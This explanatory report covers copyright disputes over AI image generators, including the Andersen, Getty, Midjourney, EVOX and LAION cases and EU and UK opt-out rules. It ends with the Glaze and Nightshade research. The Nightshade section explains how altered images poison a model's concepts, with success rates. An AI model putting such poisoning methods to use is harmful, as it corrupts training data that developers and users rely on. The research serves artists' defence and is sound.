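The two book rulings disagree mainly on the fourth factor. A generator could hurt an artist's market by producing copies of her pictures that people use in place of the originals. It could deprive her of fees from companies that train on her work. Or it could fill the market with new pictures that compete with hers without copying them, which lawyers call market dilution.

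Memorisation is too rare for the substitute copies to matter much to most artists. Judges disagree about whether the lost fees count as harm. The *Ross* trial judge counted harm to a possible market for AI training data, while Alsup and Chhabria did not. Chhabria objected that the argument is circular, because an owner loses a fee only if the company was legally obliged to pay it, which is the question the judge has to answer. But agencies such as Shutterstock sell pictures to AI companies for training, so artists can at least show that the market exists.

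Alsup rejected the dilution argument entirely. He wrote that the authors' complaint was no different from objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce an explosion of competing works. On this view, copyright exists to encourage new works and does not protect an author from competitors who have copied nothing of hers.

Chhabria thought the comparison missed the point, since a class of schoolchildren cannot write countless books in a few minutes. He thought dilution would often be enough to defeat fair use. He also thought it would hurt little-known writers of romances or spy novels more than famous writers, because readers could easily swap one such book for another. Barceló (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, summarises the judge's warning that it is hard to justify copying books to build a very profitable tool that enables a potentially endless stream of competing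 works.

Meta won anyway. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs had to win decisively on market harm because Chhabria found the use so transformative, and that they had offered no evidence of dilution. The law firm McDermott quotes Chhabria as writing that the ruling shows only that "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments" and failed to build a record for the right one.

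Chhabria seems to be right on the facts. Human students also learn from books and then compete with their authors, but the law has tolerated this partly because each student takes years to train and then works slowly. A program that makes billions of pictures a week removes that limit. The fourth fair use factor concerns the use's effect on the market for the work, and it does not obviously exclude effects from pictures that copy nothing.

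Chhabria's theory is weaker on the law. Courts normally ask whether the new work takes the place of the old one because it contains some of the old one's expression. If any competition counts, an art school that photocopied a painting for a lesson might be held responsible for competition from its graduates. Chhabria would reply that this effect is tiny, but the statute doesn't specify how much competition is too much.

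Dilution also raises a problem of causation. If Stability AI had left out all of Andersen's pictures, the model would have lost only a few of its 2.3 billion training images. It would still make web comics that compete with hers, though it might not respond to her name. For nearly every artist, the copying of their own work does almost no harm. But in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose*, a 1994 case about a song parody, the Supreme Court said that judges must also consider what would happen if the same conduct became widespread. If every company copied every artist, the harm could be large even though no single copy caused it. This suits a class action quite well, because the class can argue about the harm its members suffered together.

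The artists therefore need figures on commissions, prices and licence fees before and after the generators arrived, and some reason to attribute the change to training on their work. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* did not have this evidence. The expert reports due on 8 December are the artists' main chance to provide it. The companies can respond with evidence that demand for pictures has grown or that artists use the tools themselves.

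Other judges will probably rule first. Judge Eumi Lee held hearings in October 2026 on whether Anthropic could use song lyrics to train Claude. She seemed open to the idea that "mash-up" lyrics could be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Nine days later she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about which kinds of output were at issue, as Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports. She appears not to have ruled by early December. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee stays Concord Music v. Anthropic* (2026) lists other fair use disputes involving OpenAI, Nvidia and the music generator Suno, all with earlier dates than Andersen's. None of these trial-court rulings would bind Orrick, but he will have many more of them to read in September 2027 than he would have had on the original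 schedule.

### Why nobody owns a style

Andersen originally complained that a program could draw like her. Copyright gives her little help with this, because courts usually treat style as an idea, which anyone may use, rather than as expression. Anyone may draw a round-eyed girl with messy black hair who worries about her weekend, but may not copy Andersen's drawings of one or redraw them closely.

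Courts do not always separate style cleanly from protected expression. In 1987 a federal judge in New York held that the poster for the film *Moscow on the Hudson* infringed a famous New Yorker cover by Saul Steinberg, which shows the world shrinking beyond Manhattan. The judge called style "one ingredient" of expression and counted the resemblance in style against the studio. But the poster also copied Steinberg's layout and details of his buildings, and the similar style alone would probably not have been enough.

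AI companies rely heavily on the distinction. The photography company EVOX sued Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt over its pictures of cars. In October 2026 the three companies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the outputs copied only a photographic "look", according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026).

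The rule that no one can own a style has good reasons behind it. Artists learn by imitation, and movements such as Impressionism consist of people painting in similar ways. If styles had owners, companies with large catalogues and legal departments would benefit most. A studio could claim the look of a generation of cartoons and sue young animators who grew up watching them and draw in that style. Andersen might also have trouble proving that no earlier cartoonist had drawn like her.

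The artists reply that their clients are usually buying a style. Someone who commissions a book cover from Rutkowski wants a new picture that looks like his work, not a copy of an old one. If a generator supplies that picture, he loses the job even though no protected detail was copied. In September 2022 Melissa Heikkilä reported in MIT Technology Review that his name had appeared in about 93,000 prompts on Lexica, a site that indexed Stable Diffusion pictures, while Michelangelo and Picasso had each appeared in about 2,000 or fewer. Rutkowski said that when he searched for his name online, he found work that was not his, so he was losing control of his name as well as possible commissions, even if no painting was copied.

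Human imitators have always done some of this, and the law has let them. The artists answer that a human imitator needs years of practice, usually develops a manner of their own and can paint only so many pictures. They also point out that the generator needed Rutkowski's paintings to learn to link his name to his style, and that the company copied them without asking. The second point is stronger because it ties the injury to copying, which copyright does cover.

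It also suggests a way to deal with the injury without giving anyone ownership of a style. Any unlawful act would be the copying of whole paintings for training, and lost commissions could count as part of its effect on the market. The U.S. Copyright Office took roughly this position in a May 2025 report on AI training. It accepted that style is not protected but said that imitation made possible by training on a creator's work may affect that creator's market, and that this can count under the fourth fair-use factor. The report does not bind judges, and the approach works only if they accept some version of Chhabria's theory. Still, it fits the facts better than treating the pictures as copies or the lost work as irrelevant.

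The artists also have narrower claims against Midjourney. False endorsement concerns the use of a name, so they would not need to own a style. They would need to show that customers are likely to think the artists approved, which may be difficult because many people who type "in the style of" probably know that the artist was not involved. Trade dress comes closest to protecting a style directly, but the artists would have to prove that the public recognises a certain look as coming from one person. Andersen and Rutkowski might be able to prove this, but most working illustrators could not.

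Companies can also weaken the link between artists' names and their styles. When Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2 in November 2022, it replaced the part of the model that interprets prompts, and Rutkowski's name stopped having much effect. Mostaque said the company had not removed artists from the training data. Some users complained that the new version was worse, and by the following summer, one of them had fine-tuned a model to imitate Rutkowski's style again.

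## Getty Images and the Hollywood studios in court

While the artists in *Andersen v. Stability AI* wait for a ruling on training, companies that own or license large numbers of pictures have brought their own cases. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI in London in 2023. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued Midjourney in California in 2025. EVOX, which photographs cars, sued Stability AI and three other companies in July 2026. These plaintiffs can pay for years of litigation, and most own something that few illustrators have, such as a famous character, a registered trade mark or a hundred thousand photographs of the same kind.

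### The claims Getty dropped

Getty sells licences to hundreds of millions of photographs, illustrations and videos. Every picture on its websites carries a grey watermark with the name of Getty or iStock, its cheaper sister site, and only paying customers get a copy without it. In January 2023 Getty complained to Stability AI that about 12 million links to its pictures had gone into training data.

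The trial took place in June 2025. Shortly before closing speeches, Getty dropped its two main copyright claims, for reasons set out in the High Court's judgment, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025). In the bigger claim, Getty alleged that Stability AI had copied its pictures for training. British copyright law covers copying in Britain, and although Stability AI is an English company, it stored the pictures and trained its models on Amazon's cloud servers. Getty conceded that there was no evidence of any training in the United Kingdom.

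Getty had also claimed that some of Stable Diffusion's output infringed its copyright. Stability AI had already blocked the prompts behind Getty's examples, so Getty had most of what a court order would have given it. Getty's claim that Stability AI had infringed its database rights depended on the other two claims and ended when they did.

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith formally dismissed these claims that December in the High Court case *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025). She insisted that the order record that Getty had abandoned them, so that nobody could later say the court had decided them. English judges have therefore still not ruled on whether a company may train an image generator in Britain on scraped pictures.

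Getty is also suing in the United States, where it dropped a case in Delaware and refiled it in the Northern District of California, according to Mills & Reeve's *Getty Images v Stability AI arguments on infringement of copyright* (2025). The same federal court is hearing Andersen's case. Where the model was trained should be much less of a problem there, but Getty will have to overcome a fair use defence, which English law does not have in that general form.

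### What counts as an infringing copy

Getty still had a claim about the finished model. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 forbids companies to import or distribute an "infringing copy" if they know or have reason to believe that it is one. The term covers an imported article, such as a pirated book printed abroad, whose making would have infringed copyright in Britain. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy because making it had involved copying Getty's photographs, and that everyone who downloaded it in Britain was therefore importing one.

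Stability AI replied that an "article" has to be a physical object, but Smith held that a file can be an article, because the Act defines copying to include storing a work "in any medium by electronic means" and people now keep copies in the cloud.

She then ruled against Getty on the meaning of "copy". Both sides relied on *Sony v Ball*, a 2004 case about a memory chip that held copied data for a fraction of a second. The judge in that case had said that whether an article infringes depends on how it was made, and that it need not still hold the copy. Getty argued from this that a model made using copies infringes as soon as it exists. Smith answered that the chip had at least held a copy briefly, whereas the weights never had. The copies were held in storage and in the memory of the training computers while the program adjusted the weights. She called the weights "purely the product of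 the patterns and features which they have learnt".

Her reading seems the better one, because otherwise "infringing copy" could include many things that nobody would call copies. On Getty's argument, if a historian photocopied articles abroad without permission while writing a book, a bookseller who knew this might be unable to import the book. Getty could fairly reply that copying pictures is part of making a model, while photocopying is only preparation for writing, but neither the book nor the model would contain a copy of the original. Getty's lawyers had a stronger point about the consequences of Smith's ruling, which lets a company copy pictures in a country that allows it, or where nobody sues, and then supply the resulting model to British customers.

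The ruling also rests on a concession by Getty, which did not argue that Stable Diffusion stored its photographs and had no evidence that the model had memorised any of them. Experts on both sides agreed that the model can produce nearly identical copies of some training images. Anyone who could prove that her picture was among them would have a different case, and *Sony v Ball* would help her. Andersen's group is making a version of that argument in California, though the extraction experiments suggest that it would succeed for very few pictures.

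### What Getty could win on appeal

Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on this point, accepting that reasonable lawyers might disagree with her. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, and appears not to have ruled by early December. The court will not decide whether training is lawful, because Getty abandoned that claim.

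Smith made findings of fact in case the appeal judges overturn her ruling. She found that people in Britain had downloaded Stable Diffusion many times, perhaps millions, and that each download counted as an import. But customers of DreamStudio, Stability AI's own online service, import nothing, because the model stays on servers abroad. If Getty wins the appeal, companies that publish their weights could be liable in Britain, while those that keep their models on foreign servers, as Midjourney does, could go on selling pictures to British customers. This would be an odd result for photographers, who lose just as much business to a hosted generator as to a downloaded one.

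Smith also found that Stability AI had known enough to be liable if the model were an infringing copy. The company called no witness on the question, but Getty had its internal messages. In June 2022, before the public release, Mostaque and his staff discussed removing watermarked pictures from the data. They expected people who had not been paid to complain "when they perceive it to threaten their livelihoods". In February 2023 an employee wrote that every model then in development was "not releasable", partly because of copyright.

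*Getty granted appeal bid in UK AI images dispute but costs mount* (Hersey, 2025) reports that each side had spent more than £7 million by December 2025 and that Smith regarded Stability AI as the overall winner so far. Getty responded that even "well-resourced" companies struggle to protect their work, according to *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’* (Tobitt, 2025).

### Watermarks and missing contracts

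Getty won only its claim about watermarks. Early versions of Stable Diffusion had been trained on so many watermarked photographs that they sometimes put distorted watermarks on new pictures. Getty argued that this infringed its trade marks because customers might think the pictures came from Getty or had its approval.

Smith agreed in a handful of cases. Version 1 had produced iStock marks for people using Stability AI's own online services, and version 2 had put a Getty mark on a picture of a Japanese temple garden. She held that Stability AI was not responsible for copies of version 1 that academic researchers had posted online. She found no evidence that anyone in Britain had generated either mark with the later versions. She also rejected the claim that the marks had harmed Getty's reputation, and called her findings "historic and extremely limited in scope". She later refused Stability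 AI permission to appeal them.

Most illustrators could not win even a trade mark claim like Getty's. Generators sometimes draw something like a signature in the corner of a picture, but few artists have registered their signatures as trade marks.

Getty found it unexpectedly hard to prove that it owned its photographs. It relied on a sample of 17, which ownership problems reduced to 13, according to *Stability AI defeats Getty Images copyright claims* by Bird & Bird, which acted for Stability AI. Smith then found that Getty had not shown that it owned two of the 13, both of storm clouds over the Gabba cricket ground in Brisbane. Getty said that the photographer had worked for one of its Australian companies since 1998, but that company did not exist until 2006, and his only surviving contract was with a different company.

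Getty generally needs an exclusive licence to sue over pictures it does not own. Smith ruled on fourteen sample contracts and found that seven were not exclusive. She also declined to estimate how many of Getty's pictures Stability AI had used, because an image in a dataset may have been filtered out before training.

An individual illustrator would find it easier to establish ownership, because she usually owns the copyright in what she draws and does not have to register it in Britain. But she is unlikely to have £7 million, and one attempt to share the cost through a representative claim has already failed. Getty asked for the photographer Thomas Barwick's company, one of its suppliers, to represent about 50,000 others in the same position. Smith refused in January 2025, months before the trial.

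### Characters that everyone recognises

The studios' case against Midjourney focuses on the images it generates. Disney and Universal sued in June 2025, calling the service "a virtual vending machine" for unauthorised copies, and Warner Bros. brought a similar suit that the court has joined to theirs. The characters at issue include Darth Vader, Yoda, Bart Simpson, Superman and Bugs Bunny.

Mishcon de Reya's *Generative AI*, a law firm's list of cases, summarises the first complaint. The studios filled the complaint with pictures of their characters and Midjourney's pictures of them. They say the characters appear even when users don't ask for them by name, and that Midjourney shows subscribers' pictures of them to other people on its "Explore" page. The studios had asked Midjourney to block such pictures, and it responded by releasing newer versions of its image generator.

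American copyright protects a distinctive character as well as particular pictures of that character. A new picture of Darth Vader on a surfboard could therefore infringe even though no film contains that scene. Disney does not have to find a frame of *Star Wars* in Midjourney's weights or show that the program reproduced one, so the studios avoid the memorisation problem that Andersen's group faces.

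The studios also have better evidence than most illustrators, because their characters' faces appear all over the web in film stills, posters, toys and fan drawings, and a generator learns them very well. Copyright does not cover an illustrator's style.

A few illustrators could use the studios' approach. Andersen draws the same young woman in most of her comics. If a judge found that character distinctive enough, Andersen could compare Midjourney's pictures with it, as Disney does with Yoda. The approach would not work for Greg Rutkowski, who paints different dragons and battles each time.

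European courts may also become open to claims about output. An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot gives answers that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. That case concerns news articles, and the court does not have to follow its adviser.

### Midjourney's defence

Midjourney's main defence is fair use. It also told the court in August 2025 that its program is a tool users express themselves with, that the studios could have sent takedown notices for pictures they objected to, and that the studios profit from AI tools themselves and "cannot have it both ways".

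The argument about notices is weak. A notice can remove one picture of Yoda from the Explore page, but the next subscriber can generate another. The studios had asked for a filter, which would prevent the program from making such pictures.

Fair use may be a much stronger defense for Midjourney's training than for the images it generates. Two judges have found that training language models on books was transformative, and Midjourney can argue that it used pictures to teach its program what the visible world looks like. It is much harder to find a new purpose in a picture of Yoda that someone wants because it shows Yoda. Some users will be making parodies, which American law often allows, but Midjourney would have to show that most of them are. A judge could therefore rule that training on the studios' pictures was fair use and still hold the company liable for the images it generated.

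*Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026) reports that the court refused Midjourney's request for evidence of the studios' own use of AI in mid-June 2026, and that Midjourney asked for a review on 29 June. The company argues that if the studios train models on other people's work, this shows that the industry regards the practice as fair. It also argues that the studios have "unclean hands", a principle that lets judges refuse to help someone who has behaved badly in the same matter. David Singer, the studios' lead lawyer, has called the company's tactics a "fishing expedition".

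Industry practice has some relevance to whether a use is fair. But if Disney had scraped other people's pictures, the obvious inference would be that Disney might owe those people money too. If the studios turned out to pay for their training data, they could also use this against Midjourney, to show that there is a market for such licences and that Midjourney avoided paying.

### Liability for what users make

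In July 2026 Midjourney asked the judge, John Kronstadt, to reject the studios' claim that it is responsible for infringement by its users. It relied on *Cox v. Sony*, a Supreme Court case about an internet provider whose customers had pirated music. Under *Cox*, the company must have intended the infringement for such a claim to succeed, and knowing that some customers infringe is not enough.

Midjourney certainly knew about the infringement, because the studios had told it. It is less clear whether Midjourney intended it. The studios can argue that a company that refuses to add a filter and displays the results to other customers wants the infringement to continue. Midjourney can reply that people use its program for many kinds of pictures and that it never set out to sell images of Darth Vader.

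The comparison with an internet provider is flawed because Cox carried files that other people had made, while Midjourney's program makes the picture itself, as Grok did when it made images of undressed women on X. If Midjourney itself does the copying, the studios do not need the claim that the motion challenges, so Kronstadt could grant the motion and leave most of their case intact. He had not ruled by mid-October.

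The answer also matters to illustrators. If the law treats the user as the maker of the picture, an artist whose drawings a generator copies closely would have to find and sue individual users, most of whom would not be worth suing.

### Midjourney's training data

On 29 September 2026 Magistrate Judge Joel Richlin approved an agreement on how Midjourney will hand over its training data. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) gives the terms. Midjourney must identify every place where it stores the images and videos used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. It must then copy everything, including the captions, to cloud storage that only the studios' outside lawyers and experts control. A named person must swear that the company has left nothing out, and the studios can question that person under oath. The two sides are splitting the costs.

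The studios' experts can count the pictures of each character in the training data and check whether the captions named them, which should settle matters that Getty could not prove in London. If thousands of film stills were captioned "Yoda", it would be hard to argue that the generated images resemble him by accident.

Midjourney is also a defendant in Andersen's case, but the order does not give her lawyers this copy of the data. They would have to obtain their own, though they can now point out that the company has agreed to produce the same data for someone else.

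### EVOX and the time limit

EVOX says about 104,000 of its car photographs were in the LAION datasets used to train Stable Diffusion. It is suing Stability AI, Runway, DeviantArt and Hugging Face, which distributes the model. LAION published its list of images, so EVOX could search it for its photographs without a court order like the one against Midjourney.

The same openness may count against EVOX. US law normally gives a copyright owner three years to sue. According to PayAuthors, Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt filed motions to dismiss the case on 12 October. Stability AI argues that Stable Diffusion and the LAION lists were public by October 2022, so EVOX sued too late in July 2026. EVOX can answer that publishing a list of billions of links did not make one photography company aware that its car photos were included. If the judge sides with Stability AI, many illustrators who have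 not sued over the early versions may also be too late. A pending class action normally pauses the time limit for people it would cover, so those in Andersen's proposed class are probably safer.

Stability AI also wants the court to rule now that training was fair use. This seems premature, since the company would have to win on the complaint alone, before either side has produced evidence about the market for car pictures. Like Midjourney, it argues that users make the images, and it relies on *Cox*.

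EVOX also argues that the generated pictures lack its watermark and that this amounts to removing its copyright notice. Stability AI replies that a new picture never had the watermark. Runway and DeviantArt add that they did not train the model. The hearing is set for 11 January 2027, eight months before the summary judgment hearing in Andersen's case.

### What an illustrator would gain

| Plaintiff | What it must prove | Main difficulty | What a win would bring an illustrator with no famous character |
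|---|---|---|---|
| Getty, on appeal | A model trained on its pictures is an "infringing copy", even if it stores none | The judge held that a copy must at some point have contained the work | A possible claim in Britain against companies that distribute such models, at her own expense |
| The studios | Midjourney's pictures copy their characters, and Midjourney is responsible | Fair use, and the argument that users make the pictures | Very little, unless the judge also rules against the training |
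| EVOX | The companies copied its photographs for training, and it sued in time | Fair use and the three-year limit | A precedent that other judges could follow but would not have to |
| Andersen's group | The companies copied the artists' work for training | Fair use, and evidence of harm to their market | A share of any payment, if the judge certifies a class that includes her |

The studios have the strongest evidence, but their victory might do the least for anyone else. Midjourney could satisfy them by buying a licence for their characters or by adding a filter that refuses named characters such as Yoda, which would not help an illustrator. In Getty's case, Stability AI similarly blocked the prompts Getty had used as examples, and Getty dropped the claim.

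A ruling against Midjourney on training would be far more useful to her, because it would apply to ordinary drawings as well as film characters. But the studios can settle before any such ruling, and they have good reason to if Midjourney offers enough money.

Damages widen the difference between companies with large catalogues and individual artists. In the United States, owners who registered their works in time can claim fixed damages instead of proving their losses, normally at least $750 a work. If EVOX had registered all 104,000 photographs separately, the minimum would be $78 million, though it would be much less if the company had registered them in batches. For an illustrator with ten registered drawings, the minimum would be $7,500, which would not cover a lawyer's fees for long, and many illustrators have registered nothing.

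A large catalogue is also easy to license. Getty can offer an AI company millions of pictures with detailed captions under a single contract. Since 2023 it has also sold its own image generator, trained on its licensed library. In June 2026 Getty announced a deal with OpenAI. Gould (2026), in *Why is the world’s largest image library partnering with OpenAI?*, calls the deal a display agreement, so it presumably covers showing Getty's pictures to users but not training on them. She also asks what such a deal means for the fair treatment of artists.

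What a photographer who supplies Getty earns depends mainly on the contract with the agency, which sets what the agency may sell and how it shares the fee. An illustrator who publishes only on her own website gets nothing from the deal.

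## Opt-outs, Glaze and Nightshade

Most illustrators will never sue an AI company, and those who have are still waiting for a ruling on training. Meanwhile, illustrators can opt out by publishing a notice that they don't permit training on their work, or they can alter their image files so that a model trained on them learns the wrong thing. An opt-out works only if companies look for it and obey it. Altering files doesn't require the companies' cooperation, but researchers have found ways to undo the changes.

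### Reserving a picture under EU law

The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets people copy works for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis that looks for patterns, trends and correlations. Article 3 covers research organisations, and artists cannot opt out of it. Article 4 covers everyone else, including companies, as long as they have lawful access to the work and its owner has not "expressly reserved" its use.

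The AI Act of 2024 requires makers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting these reservations, so EU lawmakers evidently thought that Article 4 applies to AI training. According to the Act's preamble, the requirement also covers companies that train their models outside the EU, so the law firm Freshfields expects European rulings on opt-outs to matter globally.

Owners of work on the open web should make the reservation machine-readable, so that programs collecting pictures can detect it. The usual method is robots.txt, a small text file in which a website's owner lists the pages that automated programs should not visit. A photographer with her own site can add a few lines telling a particular company's program to stay out, but an illustrator who posts on Instagram cannot, because Instagram controls the file. She can put a notice inside the picture file instead,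 but many sites strip it out, as they do with signed records.

The directive's preamble also mentions a website's terms and conditions as a way to reserve rights, but judges have disagreed about whether a machine can be expected to read terms written in ordinary prose.

### Kneschke v. LAION

Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, found one of his pictures in LAION's dataset. LAION had downloaded it from a stock photo agency's website to check whether the picture matched its description. Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted* reports that the agency's terms prohibited "automated programs" from downloading its pictures, and Kneschke argued that this was a valid opt-out.

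The Regional Court of Hamburg dismissed his claim on 27 September 2024. The English text of the judgment in Pesch (2025), *The case of LAION*, shows that the judges treated compiling a free dataset as non-commercial research, regardless of what companies later did with it. Rightsholders cannot opt out of research mining, so the agency's terms made no difference. The judges remarked in passing that a reservation in plain language might well count as machine-readable, because software can now understand sentences.

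The Higher Regional Court rejected Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025, according to its press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, 2025). The appeal judges held that LAION could rely on both the research exception and the general one. They took a stricter view of the agency's terms, finding that Kneschke had not shown that a program could have understood such a clause in 2021, when LAION downloaded the picture. He was also owed no payment, according to heise online's *AI Training*. The judges allowed a further appeal, and Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* lists the case as pending at the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court.

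The appeal judges' approach seems sensible for 2021, but it should help artists whose work was copied later. A company that sells a chatbot able to summarise a contract can hardly claim today that its software cannot understand "no automated downloading". If the Federal Court also goes by the technology available at the time of copying, Kneschke could lose while someone with the same clause and a picture copied in 2026 wins.

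Judges in other countries have also disagreed. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* compares the Hamburg ruling with a Dutch and a Danish one. The Dutch ruling, from 2024, required that automated systems be able to detect and process a reservation in practice, while the Danish ruling, from October 2025, accepted a ban written into an ordinary web page. Neither the Dutch nor the Danish case concerned AI training. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) calls the Hamburg appeal the first ruling to seriously examine what "machine-readable" means for AI.

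The Hamburg rulings concerned only LAION's download for making a dataset. A company that trains a generator makes its own copies, and must respect opt-outs when it does so, unless it qualifies as a research organisation. The rulings therefore don't let Stability AI ignore a valid opt-out just because LAION could.

Artists would benefit most from an agreed list of opt-out signals that companies must recognise. The AI industry wants standards too. Writing for a tech-industry policy site, Wham (2026) warns in *Copyright & AI* that the European Commission could make AI development harder and more expensive by requiring companies to follow ineffective opt-out methods, and asks it to support international standards instead. Companies reasonably want to avoid searching for dozens of signals, but if a short list leaves out the method an illustrator has already used, she has in effect not opted out.

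### Britain's unfinished choice

British law requires permission for commercial text and data mining because its exception covers only non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed an opt-out system similar to the EU's. Paul McCartney and Elton John were among the opponents, according to IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026), and on 18 March 2026 the government said the opt-out was no longer its preferred option.

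The UK government has not chosen an alternative. In October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the parliamentary committee on culture, wrote to the minister for creative industries to ask which department was in charge of the subject. In the letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she also asked when the government would publish its review of how creators can control their work online, and what it was doing to support collective licensing, in which many artists license their work through one body. In August the government had told signatories of Edward Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, which calls for a legal duty to disclose training data, that the same review would look at how companies disclose it.

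So permission remains the rule in Britain by default, but its protection is limited because, as Getty found, it does not apply to training abroad.

The dispute has spread to Australia, where a leaked government plan for an opt-out drew protests in October. All 23 member organisations of the Creators' Rights Alliance, a British coalition, signed a letter against it, according to the alliance's *Alliance members write joint letter to the Australian Government* (2026).

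In *The Battle for Data*, a study funded by Meta, Biga (2026) makes the economic case for the opt-out. He argues that a country that restricts mining too tightly gives up the chance to have models that understand its own language and culture, and that an opt-out lets companies work without a licence for every item while owners keep some control. He concedes that easier access to data means smaller direct benefits for the people who own it. He adds that copyright still applies to what a model produces, so the law can protect artists at that stage as well as during training. That protection covers Disney's characters, but it offers little to an illustrator whose clients are paying for her style.

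### What an opt-out cannot reach

An artist's opt-out usually applies to a particular place on the web, so it does not cover copies of her pictures elsewhere. A fan may repost a drawing on a forum, and a client may use it on a product page. Neither site carries her notice, and she may not know about either copy. This matters more for popular work, because a model is most likely to memorise pictures that have been copied many times, and opt-outs cover those pictures worst.

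A better opt-out would identify the picture instead of its web address. LAION has used fingerprints to find known abuse images, and a register of reserved pictures could work in a similar way. Someone would have to run the register, and the law would have to require companies to use it.

An opt-out does not change a model that has already been trained. Deleting a link from a dataset leaves the model's weights as they were, and nobody can recall the open-weight models released in 2022. An opt-out can at best keep a picture out of later versions, and artists have no easy way to check whether it did.

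A permission rule would share this last weakness but handle reposted copies better. Under an opt-out, a company can take any copy that carries no notice, such as one a fan posted on a forum. A permission rule would still require the company to get permission to use that copy.

### Glaze

In 2022 the illustrator Kim Van Deun wrote to a computer security lab at the University of Chicago that had made Fawkes, a program that alters photographs of people to confuse facial recognition. She wondered whether something similar could protect her art. Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* traces the lab's work for artists to that e-mail. The lab released the resulting program, Glaze, for free in March 2023.

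Glaze is designed to stop style mimicry, in which someone fine-tunes an existing generator on as few as 20 of an artist's pictures. The program slightly changes the pixels of each picture before the artist posts it. The Glaze Project gives the example of a realistic charcoal portrait that looks unchanged to people but that a model may interpret as an abstract painting in the style of Jackson Pollock.

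To do this, Glaze first picks a target style that is clearly different from the artist's own, and uses a generator to repaint her picture in that style with the same subject and layout. It then looks for the change that moves the original as close as possible to the repainted version, as a model represents them, while staying hard to see. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*, write the problem as

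$$\min_{\delta_x}\; \mathrm{Dist}\big(\Phi(x+\delta_x),\; \Phi(\Omega(x,T))\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_x| < p$$

Here $x$ is the original picture, $\delta_x$ is the change to its pixels, $T$ is the target style and $\Omega(x,T)$ is $x$ repainted in that style. $\Phi$ is the feature extractor, the part of a generator that turns a picture into a shorter list of numbers, and $\mathrm{Dist}$ measures how far apart two such lists are. $|\delta_x|$ measures how visible the change is to people, and $p$ is Glaze's upper limit on that visibility.

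Glaze works because of the repainted version of the picture. Earlier tools pushed a picture's whole representation away from the original, and used most of the tiny permitted change on features unrelated to style, such as the position of a tree. The repainted version shows the same tree in the same place, so nearly all of its difference from the original is style.

In practice the program solves a slightly different problem that combines the two requirements:

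$$\min_{\delta_x}\; \big\lVert \Phi(x+\delta_x) - \Phi(\Omega(x,T)) \big\rVert_2^2 \;+\; \alpha \cdot \max\big(\mathrm{LPIPS}(\delta_x) - p,\; 0\big)$$

LPIPS is a standard measure of how different two pictures look to people. The second term is zero as long as the change stays within the limit $p$. Beyond that limit, the term grows at a rate set by $\alpha$, which pushes the program back towards a fainter change. The program adjusts the pixels 500 times, which took a little over a minute per picture on a powerful graphics card and about seven minutes on an ordinary processor.

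### What the artists thought of it

The researchers imitated 13 artists, four of them living professionals who lent unpublished work. They asked artists to judge the results because no formula can measure whether a program has captured a painter's style. Participants saw four of an artist's real pictures beside four imitations and rated how well Glaze had protected the style.

Without Glaze, the imitations nearly always worked, and raters judged the style protected in fewer than 5% of cases. With $p$, the limit on how much Glaze alters a picture, set at 0.05, that figure was about 93%. Software placed 96% of the imitations in a different genre from the artist's own. More than 92% of the 1,156 artists in the main survey said they would be willing to post pictures altered to this degree. Raising $p$ to 0.2 increased protection only to about 96%, and the share of artists willing to post such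 pictures fell to a third, so 0.05 was a good choice.

The participants were recruited through professional networks, and most already worried about AI, so they may have been quick to see an imitation as a failure. They also counted an imitation as a failure if it was only ugly, which is fair because a client is unlikely to use an ugly imitation in place of the artist's work. The automated check suggests that the effect was real, but the exact percentage is less reliable.

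Established artists are harder to protect, because people have already downloaded their older work. When Glaze had altered only a quarter of the pictures used for the imitation, the protection was still rated successful 87% of the time. An artist whose copied pictures all date from before Glaze gets no protection. The Glaze Project also says that the tool does little for styles that a generator learned in its original training, such as Van Gogh's or popular kinds of anime. It says the tool's changes show more on flat colours and smooth backgrounds, so a cartoonist like Sarah Andersen is harder to protect than a painter in oils.

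### Nightshade

Glaze does little against a company that trains a new generator on hundreds of millions of pictures, because one artist's altered files are too small a share of the training data. The same lab made Nightshade to counter this kind of training by spoiling what a model learns about one concept, such as "dog", for everyone who uses the model.

Nightshade alters a photograph of a dog so that people still see a dog but a model's feature extractor registers something close to a cat. The picture keeps the caption "dog", so a model that trains on enough of these pairs learns to connect the word with cats. The method works because even a huge dataset contains few pictures of most things. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) found that more than 92% of the nouns in one collection of 600 million pictures each appeared with fewer than 0.04% of them.

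The researchers tested four generators: one they trained from scratch on a million pictures, and three existing ones, including Stable Diffusion XL, that they updated with 100,000 new pictures each. About 50 altered pictures were enough to make the model draw the wrong thing 70–80% of the time, and 200 raised this above 84%. The damage also spread to related words. A model trained on altered dog pictures also failed at puppies and huskies, and one trained on altered "fantasy art" could no longer imitate the fantasy painter Michael Whelan.

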